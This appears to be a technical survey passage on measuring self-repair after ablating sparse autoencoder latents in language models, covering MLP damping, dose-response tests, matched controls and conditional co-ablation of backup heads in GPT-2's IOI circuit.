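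They also removed the leak by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually reducing the negative side of the gate function to zero. The cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, but only to −0.170 in a copy trained on the same text with the gate unchanged. The damping of the previous layer's output also vanished, so the leak was its main cause in this model. Removing the leak raised the model's loss from 2.723 to 2.888, so it is still unclear whether the model benefits from the damping.

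On average, the next gated MLP cancels 15–46% of a direction added to the residual stream. If this holds for decoder directions, an MLP with a damping of 0.30 would restore about 0.24 of the running example's 0.80 logits because it would write less against the missing vector. This would require no backup and would not depend on what the latent represents. But the effect varies widely between directions, and the MLP amplifies between a fifth and a third of them. Dam and Gopalakrishnan say that testing particular features would need a feature dictionary, which a sparse autoencoder provides.

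A researcher can account for this general damping by also removing a control vector from the same layer and comparing how much of each vector the next MLP writes back. The control should be another latent's decoder direction, scaled to the same length. A random direction is less suitable because Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that MLPs damp the outputs of other layers 4–22% more than they damp random directions. An ordinary latent might therefore seem to trigger a special response when compared with a random control.

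GPT-2, which is common in work on latents, has damping in its MLPs even though Patrawala and colleagues found no cancellation between its adjacent layers. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured this damping and found that the next layer writes enough in the same direction to outweigh it. GPT-2's MLPs have no gates, so the damping comes instead from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights.

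### Following the response into later latents

Lists of heads and neurons show where the response happened, but not always what information it carried. To identify that information, a researcher can encode the later layers' activations from both passes with sparse autoencoders trained on those layers, then list the latents that rise or fall.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, measured how ablating a single latent in GPT-2 Small changed the activations of latents in the next layer. They set the latent to zero and kept the error term. They mainly wanted to map which latents in neighbouring layers tend to fire together, and they used the ablations to check whether these links were causal. They sampled pairs of latents with different degrees of similarity. Ablating the earlier latent tended to change the later one more when their firing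 patterns were more similar, though the relationship was weak.

Ablating one latent at a time can miss causal links. Suppose two sibling latents both feed a later latent, and either is enough to make it fire. Ablating one leaves the later latent active, so the experiment finds no link between the ablated latent and the later one. This is redundancy, not self-repair, and only ablating both siblings would reveal the link.

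Two of their choices suited their purpose but make the method less useful for finding self-repair. They recorded the absolute size of the average change, which does not show whether a later latent's activation rose to compensate or fell because it had lost its input. They also sampled pairs by how often or how closely the latents fired together, which would probably miss a backup latent that is inactive until the other is ablated, since the two would rarely fire together. A search for self-repair should keep the sign of each change and include every latent that is active with or without the ablation.

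A later latent can fall after an ablation even if no head or neuron responds. Balcells and colleagues traced a latent for the word "panic" through six layers of GPT-2 Small, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between latents in adjacent layers. This is probably because the residual stream carries the same vector forward. Ablating the latent at one layer also removes the vector from the next layer's activation, which would lower the next latent directly.

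To separate this passive loss from a response, the researcher can encode a third activation, which is the clean activation at the later layer minus the original vector f d. This does not require running the model again. Suppose the later "panic" latent activates at 6.0 in the clean pass, 0.5 after this subtraction and 2.0 in the ablated pass. The missing vector accounts for the fall to 0.5, and the response of the layers in between raised the activation to 2.0. Dictionaries trained on the output of a single attention or MLP layer avoid the problem because that output contains only what the layer wrote.

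Such a dictionary can also split a component's share of the response among its latents. Multiplying each latent's change in activation by (w − w̄) · G d / S, where d is now the later latent's decoder direction, gives its change in logits. These changes, plus the change from the error term, must add up to the component's total. If the listed latents explained only 0.18 of MLP X's 0.30, the other 0.12 would come from the error term or from latents missing from the list. Contributions from residual stream dictionaries at different layers do not add up in this way, since each dictionary covers everything written to the stream before it.

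Following latents through several layers could also show whether the model restores lost features as well as lost logits, a question McGrath and colleagues left open. If a later latent fell immediately after the ablation but returned to its clean value a few layers later, the model would have rebuilt the information. If the logit recovered while the latent stayed low, the model would have restored the prediction another way. No results of this kind seem to have been published for single latents.

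### Freezing the components that responded

To test whether a component's change after an ablation helps preserve the output, the researcher repeats the ablation with that component's output fixed at its value from the unablated run and lets everything after it run normally. If the logit falls further than before, the component's change was offsetting some of the loss.

In the running example, the ablation changes the logit by −0.40 at the clean scale. Holding MLP X at its clean output removes its response of 0.30, so the change should be −0.70, provided that later layers do not react. Holding every later head and MLP at its clean output should give exactly −0.80, which is −D. Any other value points to an error in the code.

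Gupta and colleagues ran this test on attention heads. They held the selected responding heads at their clean outputs at the position where the model predicts the name. As a control, they did the same with heads that had hardly responded. The selected heads helped protect the answer in all six Pythia models, including the large ones where the net change across all heads was small. A small net change therefore does not rule out repair by individual heads.

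To run the same test on each later latent on the list, the researcher adds back the difference between its clean and ablated activations, multiplied by its decoder direction. In a residual-stream dictionary, though, this could undo the original ablation. Holding the "panic" latent at its clean value of 6.0 would restore most of the removed vector. The researcher should instead hold it at 0.5, the value it would have if the vector were missing and nothing had responded.

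The results of freezing may not match the component-by-component accounting. Suppose Head A's new output also causes a later MLP to contribute 0.08 more. The accounting attributes 0.17 to Head A and 0.08 to the MLP, but freezing Head A removes both contributions and lowers the logit by 0.25. Later layers may instead make up for Head A's missing response, in which case the logit falls by less than 0.17. Researchers therefore cannot find a group's effect by adding up the effects of freezing each component separately, and have to freeze the whole group at once.

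Freezing also cannot distinguish a backup from an erasing neuron. In the erasure example with x = 1, the intact pair contributes 0.3 to the logit and the ablated pair contributes nothing. If the later component is frozen at its clean output during the ablation, it still subtracts 0.7, so the pair contributes −0.7. The test correctly measures that the component's response raises the logit by 0.7 compared with freezing, even though the intact pair contributed only 0.3. Telling the two cases apart requires the component's clean contribution, which is negative for an erasing neuron and close to zero for a backup.

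## Testing whether compensation is a reaction or was already there

Deleting a latent lets a researcher compare only two states, one with the latent and one without it. Suppose a later neuron's contribution to the logit rises by 0.40 after the deletion. The neuron may have switched on because the latent disappeared, or it may already have been subtracting 0.40 in response to the latent and then stopped. Its contribution in the intact model is a useful but not decisive clue, because the neuron also responds to other inputs. If those inputs lead it to add 0.40, the 0.40 it subtracts in response to the latent cancels this out, and the neuron looks inactive in the intact model.

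### Removing a latent in steps

Scaling the latent down gradually gives more to go on. If the researcher removes a fraction p of it, the later layers receive

x′ = x − p f d

The direct loss is then pD, and the net compensation at that step is

C(p) = T(p) + pD

A backup that switches on should do nothing until enough of the latent is missing. A counterweight should respond in proportion to the missing part, starting with the smallest removal. It is also possible that later layers damp any small disturbance, whatever it represents, so that the response has nothing to do with this latent in particular. In the running example, later attention and MLPs restore 0.40 once the whole latent is gone. These invented curves all end at that value:

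| Explanation | 25% removed | 50% | 75% | 100% | Response to an unrelated vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup with a threshold | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Little |
| Counterweight | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Little |
| General damping | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | A similar share written back |

The steps can reveal a threshold, but distinguishing a counterweight from general damping requires a control vector. Damping can also be nonlinear. If later layers absorb small disturbances almost completely but let large ones through, the response will rise steeply and then level off.

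The curves for individual tokens are worth plotting before they are averaged. If a backup switches on at 30% removal on one token and at 80% on another, an average over many tokens will rise smoothly and hide both thresholds.

### The dose law

Nobody seems to have published such curves for single latents, but Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on the neurons that carry a model's true-or-false verdict. They used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. The statements in each pair differed only in the fact they asserted, and the model judged both correctly.

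They set the verdict neurons to a series of doses, λ, on a scale where +1 is each neuron's clean value and −1 is its value on the partner statement. For a latent that fires on only one of the two statements, λ = 1 − 2p.

At each dose, they measured how much a later direction contributed to the correct verdict. A direction here means a neuron, an output channel of an attention head, or an axis that a matrix decomposition extracts from the weights. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin between "true" and "false" words fell. This fall is the contribution E, and it includes effects that pass through later layers. Within the range from +1 to −1, they found that E roughly follows a line:

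E = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the direction gets from sources other than the verdict neurons, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ measures how strongly the direction depends on the verdict neurons. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning it supports the correct verdict more as the signal fades. Directions with a positive γ pass the signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call them relays.

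They fitted the lines to results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested the lines' predictions at two new doses, +½ and −½. The last column gives the share of the variance in the new results that the lines explained.

| Model | Later directions | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
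| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a reliable slope. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the cutoff. The typical error at the new doses was about 9% of a direction's range.

The new doses lie between the ones used for fitting, so the test shows that the response is smooth but not that it is linear. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that a quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error of a straight line. In Gemma, one neuron that promotes "wrong" contributed −1.42 on true statements in the intact model, while its fitted line gives −1.06. Past a dose of −1, the response levels off, and only ten of the 68 directions kept following their fitted lines.

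These results are also averages over hundreds of pairs. They rule out a threshold at the same dose for every statement, but not one that varies between statements.

### The same test on name movers

Ahmad and colleagues used the IOI circuit to test components that other researchers had chosen. They varied two name-mover heads in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and measured the published circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes: five backup name movers, the remaining name mover, and the copy-suppressing head in layer 10. The copy-suppressing head's slope was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

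Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The response of the third, the negative name mover in layer 11, fell and then rose. This head received much of its information about the name movers through the copy-suppressing head. When the researchers set the copy-suppressing head along with the name movers, the response became linear and its slope changed from −0.07 to −0.27. A bend in a dose curve can therefore come from an intermediary rather than a threshold, which is likely to complicate tests of latents with many layers after them.

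The count of seven depends partly on the method. With the reference values used in the true-or-false experiments, all ten heads had reliable slopes, though the lines predicted the new doses less well.

### Counterweights that look like backups

These slopes support Ahmad and colleagues' view of self-repair for the components they measured, because most of those components already depended on the signal in the intact model. But a negative slope does not mean a component was pushing the answer down.

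One Mistral neuron in layer 24 has a fitted "own" of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes about 0.002 in the intact model and 0.188 after a full swap. It is both a backup, judged by its contributions, and a counterweight, judged by its slope, because the two terms describe different properties. A direction from an attention head in layer 22 of the same model supported the correct verdict from the start, and its fitted contribution rose from 0.22 to 0.39.

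Many counterweights oppose the correct verdict in the intact model and support it after the swap. Some of this reversal follows from how E works, even though it looks like a takeover. Suppose a verdict neuron has an activation of 8 on a true statement and 0 on its false partner, and a later neuron subtracts 0.05 for each unit of that activation. In the intact model, the later neuron writes −0.40 on the true statement and 0 on the partner, so E is −0.40. After the swap, it writes 0 on the true statement and −0.40 on the partner, so E is +0.40. On the true statement, the later neuron has only stopped subtracting, so the self-repair there is 0.40, although E has changed by 0.80.

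*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a coarser version of the dose test, in which progressively more of GPT-2 Small's three name movers are removed. The response of the eight known backup heads grew as more name movers were removed, while that of randomly chosen heads stayed flat. As a group, the backups were already contributing in the intact model, with a direct contribution of 0.57. This rose to 1.68 when all three name movers were removed, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing whole heads gives too few steps to show the shape of the response, and each head may carry a different part of the signal.

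A toy model in the same paper shows how little a straight line can settle. Write q for the signal from the primary component and a for the activation of its backup, and let the output be

q + (1 − q) a

When q = 1, removing the backup changes nothing, so the backup is undetectable in the intact model. The paper compares only q = 1 with q = 0, but the formula also applies to values in between. When a = 1, the backup supplies 1 − q, which grows in exact proportion to the missing signal. A completely hidden backup can therefore pass the same test as a counterweight.

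Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results also do not exclude the other possibility, a component that responds only once most of the signal is gone.

They also suggest why self-repair looked so noisy in earlier work. Ordinary ablations change a component's output by a different amount on each prompt, so even a component with a fixed slope will seem to respond erratically. For example, replacing one name mover's output with its average put 40% of prompt pairs outside the range where the law holds, compared with 8% for another name mover. Latents could help test this idea, because deleting one always removes exactly f d. If repair still varies from token to token when the same fraction of the latent is removed, differences in ablation size can't fully explain the noise.

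It is uncertain how far this applies to latents. Ahmad and colleagues studied unusually important neurons and hand-picked later directions, and they tested only one true-or-false task at one answer position, plus the IOI circuit.

They found that in each model, directions whose input weights aligned better with the verdict neurons' output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The same comparison, using a latent's decoder direction instead of the neurons' output, could produce a shortlist of components that might counteract the latent, without running the model. Alignment doesn't show whether a component opposes the signal or passes it on. In the IOI circuit, only alignment with the weights that determine where a head attends predicted the slope.

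### What a gradient already includes

The closest evidence on latents comes from gradient estimates of the total effect, which include how later layers respond to a small change in the latent's activation. By the chain rule, the gradient sums over every path from the activation to the logit, including the direct path along the residual stream and the paths through later heads and MLPs.

Suppose a latent has a D of 0.80 and a later MLP subtracts half of whatever the latent adds. The gradient includes both effects, so it predicts a drop of 0.40 when the latent is removed. The gradient therefore already includes a counterweight's response and general damping. It does not include a backup with a threshold, because a tiny change in the intact model does not trigger the backup.

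This makes it possible to split the net compensation without running many steps. If T_g is the total effect that the gradient predicts for removing the latent, then

C = (D + T_g) + (T − T_g)

The first bracket is the response the intact model already has in proportion to the latent. The second is the part that appears only as the removal gets larger, whether through a threshold or a gentler curve. In the running example, D is 0.80 and T is −0.168. If the gradient estimate of T were −0.25, the first bracket would contribute 0.55 to the compensation and the second 0.082.

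In Guo and colleagues' four models, the gradient predicted the right sign for 91–97% of single-latent ablations with a nonzero effect. This is consistent with a smooth response, but matching signs is a weak test for thresholds. If the gradient predicts a logit drop of 0.80 and a backup then switches on and restores 0.60, the logit still falls by 0.20, as the sign predicted. The result mainly suggests that responses the gradient misses rarely reverse the whole effect.

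The steering experiments, which added or subtracted a latent's decoder direction, show how the gradient's accuracy depends on the size of the change. For small changes, the ratio between the measured and predicted effects had a median of 1.000 or 1.001 in every model. When the change was as large as the latent's maximum activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that size, its prediction was off by more than half for most latents. Deleting a latent usually removes no more than its maximum activation at any one position, so the gradient should still be informative for most ablations.

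However, Guo and colleagues calculated each steering effect from equal pushes in opposite directions, which cancels some of the curvature. If a push of size z changes the output by 0.5z + 0.2z², then pushes of +1 and −1 change it by 0.7 and −0.3. Half the difference is 0.5, which matches the gradient, but removing one unit changes the output by −0.3, not the −0.5 that the gradient predicts. The curvature that matters for ablation could be large and still not show up in this comparison. The study also measured log-probabilities rather than logits, so its results don't give C.

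### Controls for general damping

Gated MLPs damp most directions, so a linear dose-response curve for one latent is weak evidence that later layers were already offsetting that latent specifically. The researcher also needs to know how later layers respond to control vectors of the same length.

The test should measure what share of each removed vector later layers write back along its own direction. Comparing one token's logit won't work, because an unrelated control vector contributes almost nothing to that logit, so later layers could write back half of the vector without visibly changing it. If later layers write back 30% of the latent and 30% of the controls, general damping is enough to explain the result. This measure can miss a backup that restores the token's logit through another direction, so it should be reported alongside C.

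Another latent is a better control than a random direction, partly because subtracting a vector that wasn't in the residual stream isn't quite the same as removing one that was. The control latent should be active on the same token and contribute a vector of similar length. Other components may already counteract the control latent too, though, which would make the latent under study seem less unusual than it is.

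*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* shows how much size-matched controls can matter, although it tests whole blocks in image classifiers. The researchers replaced a block's output with its average and recorded how this changed the model's activations. They then applied the same change with its coordinates shuffled, which preserves its size but removes its connection to what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the shuffled changes lowered it by nearly the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points. Most of the damage therefore came from disturbing the model at that point rather than from losing what the block had computed.

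Shuffling can also make a control too harsh. In the first layer of another model, DeiT-Small, the shuffled change did 10.1 points of damage and the real one did 1.4. Shuffling moves large values into coordinates that are normally small, and language models with massive activations could have the same problem. Flipping the signs of random coordinates avoids this because every coordinate keeps its magnitude. Results from a single shuffle can also be misleading. For one block of a third model, the difference between real and shuffled damage was 1.65 points with one shuffle but 0.32 when averaged over ten.

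The same study looked for compensation by removing blocks in groups. If blocks compensate for one another, removing them together should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. For the six attention blocks of the smallest model, the damage was 6.96 times that sum. With shuffled changes, the ratio was 1.36 when each block had its own shuffle and 2.52 when blocks in the same stage of the network shared one, which keeps their changes aligned. For three of the four most strongly interacting pairs of blocks, shared shuffles reproduced nearly all of the excess damage. So the compensation in large groups depended on what the blocks computed, but the evidence for pairs is much weaker. Controls for several latents should likewise overlap with one another about as much as the latents do.

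*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides a similar control in a language model. From 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2 Small, the researchers picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how much their removal changed the output. Removing these sets did not bring out the backup name movers. A known backup outranked another head about 40% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 94% when the real name movers were removed. A general reaction to losing heads of that importance therefore can't explain these backups.

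### Why self-repair might exist

Dropout may encourage backups, but self-repair doesn't require it, since the hydra effect also occurs in models trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training favours networks that tolerate damage. If so, counterweights could also provide this tolerance, because opposing a signal in proportion to its strength makes the output less sensitive to changes in that signal. However, they also cancel part of the signal when the network is undamaged.

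Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of response in the pretrained versions of all four models, so it doesn't originate in instruction tuning either. In the pretrained Mistral model, the later components restored 24–25% of the margin the intervention had removed, compared with 8–11% after instruction tuning.

Rushing and Nanda propose a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer treats the residual stream as a guess at the next token and reduces the remaining error. Self-repair would then be later layers correcting a worse guess, as they ordinarily do. The hypothesis fits how the correct token builds up over many layers, and it explains why later heads can do the same job as earlier ones. But it doesn't predict a single dose curve, because a layer that responds to the size of the remaining error should give a smooth curve, while a head that responds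 to an unfinished task could have a threshold.

Ablating latents that promote the wrong token could distinguish iterative inference from the alternatives. Under iterative inference, removing such a latent improves the guess, so later layers have nothing to restore. A counterweight or general damping would compensate for the removal whether the token was right or wrong. Latents would suit this test well because many promote a recognisable word that often isn't the next one.

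Some self-repair may also be an artefact of ablation. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablated model can receive activations that no text would produce and that it wasn't trained to handle. They found that part of the repair was only a change in the normalization scale, after first assuming that models repaired themselves on purpose. Changing activations in small steps reduces the risk of producing unrealistic ones. Ahmad and colleagues saw compensation while the verdict neurons stayed within values they take on real statements, so extreme activations of those neurons can't have caused it.

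But a natural value for one neuron or latent doesn't make the whole activation natural. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and compared their steering vectors with the directions in which activations varied within each group. Nearly all of a typical vector's length lay outside those directions. The groups had at most 11 prompts, so they covered only a small part of the variation in ordinary text. Still, even a tiny step along a decoder direction may produce a combination of values that never occurs when the model processes text. A smooth response to that step therefore doesn't show that the same compensation happens in normal use.

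## Removing a latent together with its backups

Suppose two latents, A and B, both carry the information that the answer is "Mary", and a later MLP adds 0.8 to the logit for "Mary" if at least one of them is active. Neither latent affects the logit directly. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the MLP, but ablating both lowers the logit by 0.8. A researcher who tests latents one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither.

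### Interactions between ablated latents

The interaction between two latents is the effect of removing both, minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

I = T(A, B) − T(A) − T(B)

For latents that promote the token, a negative interaction means that the joint ablation does more damage than the single ablations predict. Three invented cases:

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
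|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either latent is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Each adds 0.4 on its own | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| The model needs both (AND) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

A latent and a later latent that it feeds can also behave like the AND case, since removing either one breaks the chain.

If A and B are at the same layer, their direct contributions add and cancel out of the formula, so any interaction between them must come from later layers or from normalization. If B is in a later layer, the interaction also includes the change in B's contribution. In the earlier breakdown of the running example, Head A contributed 0.05 in the intact model and 0.22 after the ablation. Removing the latent alone causes a drop of 0.40 at the clean scale, removing the head alone causes a drop of 0.05, and removing both causes a drop of 0.62 if nothing else responds. The interaction is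 −0.17, the negative of the change in the head's contribution.

The same calculation gives −0.30 for MLP X, whose suppression of the token fell from 0.50 to 0.20. A negative interaction can therefore come from either a backup or a component that now suppresses the token less.

The choice of metric can create interactions that don't exist in the logits. If the correct answer's logit leads by 1.0 and each of two latents contributes 0.6 to that lead, the model still answers correctly after either ablation but not after both, even though the effects on the lead add exactly. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in some layers, removing the two most French-specific latents together raised the loss on French text by more than the separate removals combined. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effects were roughly additive.

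This may be real redundancy, but it could also arise because the loss is a nonlinear function of the logits. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.99 and removing each latent lowers its logit by 1. Removing one latent raises the loss by 0.017, and removing both raises it by 0.062, nearly twice the sum of the separate increases. Where the latents barely affect the logits, as was probably the case for Japanese, their effects on the loss are also close to additive. Measuring the interaction in logits avoids this problem.

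If a gate needs several features at once, ablating them together has a smaller effect than the sum of their single effects, as in the AND case. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports removing features in threes from a model trained on single-cell data. Of 5,000 effects on other features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum of the single effects and only 7 were larger. The paper concludes that the model has no gates of this kind, but such gates would produce the same pattern, so the result is better evidence against backups among those features.

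### Conditional co-ablation

A joint ablation is only useful if the researcher knows what to remove along with the latent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* offers a way to search for it. The researcher chooses a primary set S, such as the name movers in GPT-2 Small, and removes each candidate component u twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without S. The score is the growth in the size of u's effect:

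score(u) = V[z(S) − z(S, u)] − V[z − z(u)]

z is the vector of clean logits, and z(S, u) is the vector after removing both S and u. V measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the clean probabilities and averaged over prompts. A shift common to all logits has no variance, so it doesn't affect V. Because the score covers the whole output distribution, the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer.

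A backup gets a positive score because removing it has a larger effect once S is gone. An erasing neuron usually gets a negative score because it has less to erase. If only one logit mattered, Head A's effect would grow from 0.05 to 0.22 and MLP X's would shrink from 0.50 to 0.20, so the score would separate two components that the interaction does not distinguish. However, a component whose effect goes from −0.20 to +0.20 scores zero despite restoring 0.40, so the signed interaction is still worth reporting.

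The argument for removing S first is a proof in the toy model from the previous section, where a backup has no effect until the primary component is gone. The proof compares the backup with an irrelevant unit that has the same activation but never affects the output. In the intact model, ablating either unit changes nothing, and the gradient of the output is zero for both. Any score based on a unit's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model is therefore the same for both. Once the primary component is gone, only ablating the backup changes the output.

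The proof covers perfectly dormant backups and measurements of one unit at a time, but real backups leave traces in the intact model. In the IOI circuit, ranking heads by how closely their output size tracks the name movers' finds the backups almost as well as the conditional score. Ranking them by how much they attend to the correct name works slightly better than the score, but requires knowing in advance which behavior to look for.

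### What joint ablation found in the IOI circuit

The eleven heads in the IOI experiment show how much single ablations can miss:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects are drops from an original logit difference of 2.57. Neither group looks redundant when removed alone, since removing its heads together has a slightly smaller effect than the sum of their single effects. Removing all eleven heads lowers the logit difference by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of their single effects. The two groups lower it by 0.28 and 0.30 when removed separately, so removing both causes an extra loss of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. About half of the original logit difference still remains, so these heads are not the model's only way of finding the name.

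*Conditional Co-Ablation* then tests whether the score can find the eight backups among the 141 heads that are not name movers. It reports the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head:

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
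| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |

The growth score works better than measuring heads only after the name movers are removed, because many heads that matter then also mattered before, and the score subtracts that earlier importance. The search depends on having the right primary set. Replacing the name movers with the matched sets of three other heads described earlier gave an AUC of only about 0.40. The set can be incomplete, since a single name mover was enough for 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

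The AUC of 0.941 is less decisive than it sounds, because only four of the eight backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads. Researchers had also originally identified the backups by knocking out name movers, which is close to what the score does. To check for circularity, the paper builds a second list of five dormant heads, three of them already known backups, using only attention patterns, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. The score identified the heads on this list with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

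Rescaling does not explain the result, because the known backups stood out even more clearly with the normalization scales frozen. In another control, after the name movers were removed, freezing the known backups at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight highest-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Freezing eight heads chosen because they tend to be active together with the name movers lowered it by 1.97, far more than freezing the backups did. A large drop therefore shows that the heads' responses to the removal were helping, but it doesn't identify those heads as the backups.

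The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The paper compares ranking heads by the score with ranking them by how much their response protected the model's behaviour, across four groups of primary heads and three prompt forms for each. The two rankings agreed in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The score seems good for finding strong backups but poor for ranking the other heads.

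### How much latents at one layer interact

The best measurements of interactions between latents come from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. On each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token position and removed 384 random subsets of them, keeping the error term and every other latent fixed. They used 256 subsets to fit a model that adds up a constant effect for each latent, then tested its predictions on the other 128.

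In later layers of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the additive model left a median of 1.5% to 8.2% of the output variation unexplained, depending on the model and task. Interactions were usually stronger in earlier layers. For a name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, the unexplained share was 30% at layer 4 and 1.3% at layer 10. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations of model and task. Halving the size of each removal brought the effects closer to additive in eight of the nine cases Ma and colleagues tested, so some interactions appear mainly when the change is large.

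These percentages can make redundancy look rarer than it is. If each latent in a perfect OR pair has a 50% chance of removal, the output survives three times out of four. An additive model still explains two thirds of the variation, because removing one latent matters whenever the other is also missing. Yet removing either latent alone from the intact model has no effect. An unexplained share of 5% could therefore come from an OR pair responsible for 15% of the variation.

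The effects that Ma and colleagues fitted are averages over cases where about half of the other selected latents are missing, not the effects of removing one latent from the intact model. The experiment also covers only latents that are already active at a single layer, so it can't detect a later latent that switches on in response to the removal.

Other experiments remove a whole set of latents at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* selects latents that are active on at least 90% of the prompts for a task. It compares each set with 20 control sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their latents fire. In all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, removing the selected set did more damage than removing a control set did on average.

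The number of latents removed was a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy. On a task with invented rules, removing 78 latents from one autoencoder left accuracy at 71.3%, while removing 20 from another left it at 17.9%.

The matched controls make this good evidence that the model depends on each set as a whole. Testing whether the latents in a set interact would also require measuring the effect of ablating each one alone. The selection required every latent to be active on nearly all prompts in the intact model, so it would miss a backup that becomes active only after another latent is ablated.

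### Duplicates in the dictionary and backups in later layers

A negative interaction can occur between two latents at the same layer or between a latent and its backup in a later layer, but only the second case is self-repair. If latents A and B at the same layer are duplicates, then after A is removed, B keeps supplying a signal that later layers were already receiving twice. This redundancy comes from how the dictionary divides the activation, and a coarser dictionary might have had a single latent with a large effect in place of A and B.

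The distinction holds only if the edited activation is not encoded again at A's layer. Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents active on each token, so removing one and encoding again can activate another. The new latent would look like a backup even though the language model had not responded to the removal.

Balcells and colleagues found possible OR pairs in GPT-2 Small by looking for latents that nearly always fire when either of two latents in the previous layer does. In one example, the later latent is for the word "Life", and the two earlier ones are for organisations with "Life" in their names and for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". The earlier latents can back each other up only on tokens where both fire, because when just one fires, ablating it removes the only signal.

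Similar decoder directions are not enough to identify duplicates either. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in vision encoders, which process images, unlike the models discussed so far. Li trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points, paired latents with similar directions, and compared the effects of ablating each member of a pair. A pair passed if the two effects differed by at most half the size of the original effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. When Li kept the directions identical but changed where the latents fired, none of 640 pairs passed.

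A better predictor was the difference between the vectors that the two latents write on each token, relative to the size of what the original latent writes:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. The error is small only if all three are close to 1. Predicting a pass whenever the error was at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the latents' decoder and encoder directions.

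The same formula could help find close duplicates within one dictionary, but it would miss pairs where one latent is general and the other is a narrower version that fires on only some of the same tokens.

Li also tested whether one latent had split into several in the other autoencoder. Replacing the latent with a group of up to eight raised the number of passes by at most five in any setting, whereas a weighted sum of the whole dictionary added 41 to 62. Splitting therefore explained few of the failures. If language models behave similarly, a redundant pair in one dictionary may have no equivalent in another, which is a reason to repeat the joint ablation with a second autoencoder.

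### A procedure for latents

Nobody seems to have applied conditional co-ablation to single latents. The published tests use attention heads, apart from a check that the code also runs on groups of MLP neurons. The following procedure is an extension of that work to latents:

1. Divide the prompts into a search set and a test set. On the search set, ablate the target latent and list the later latents that contribute more than before. Dictionaries trained on attention and MLP outputs are best for this.
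2. Make a separate list of latents at the target's own layer that fire on the same tokens and have similar directions, or that represent broader or narrower versions of the same thing.
3. Score every candidate with and without the target, and record its signed interaction with the target in logits.
4. Choose a small group from each list. On the test set, measure the effects of removing the target, the group, and both together.
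5. Repeat step 4 with random groups of the same size from the same layers. Then repeat it with the original group but a different target whose removal does similar damage.

The random latents should match the candidates' activity after the target is removed. A dormant backup is inactive in the intact model, so matching there would select other inactive latents, many of which would stay inactive after the removal and make the comparison too easy. The second target serves the same purpose as the wrong primary sets in the IOI experiment. If ablating the group has just as large an effect after an unrelated latent is removed, the group isn't a specific backup for the original target.

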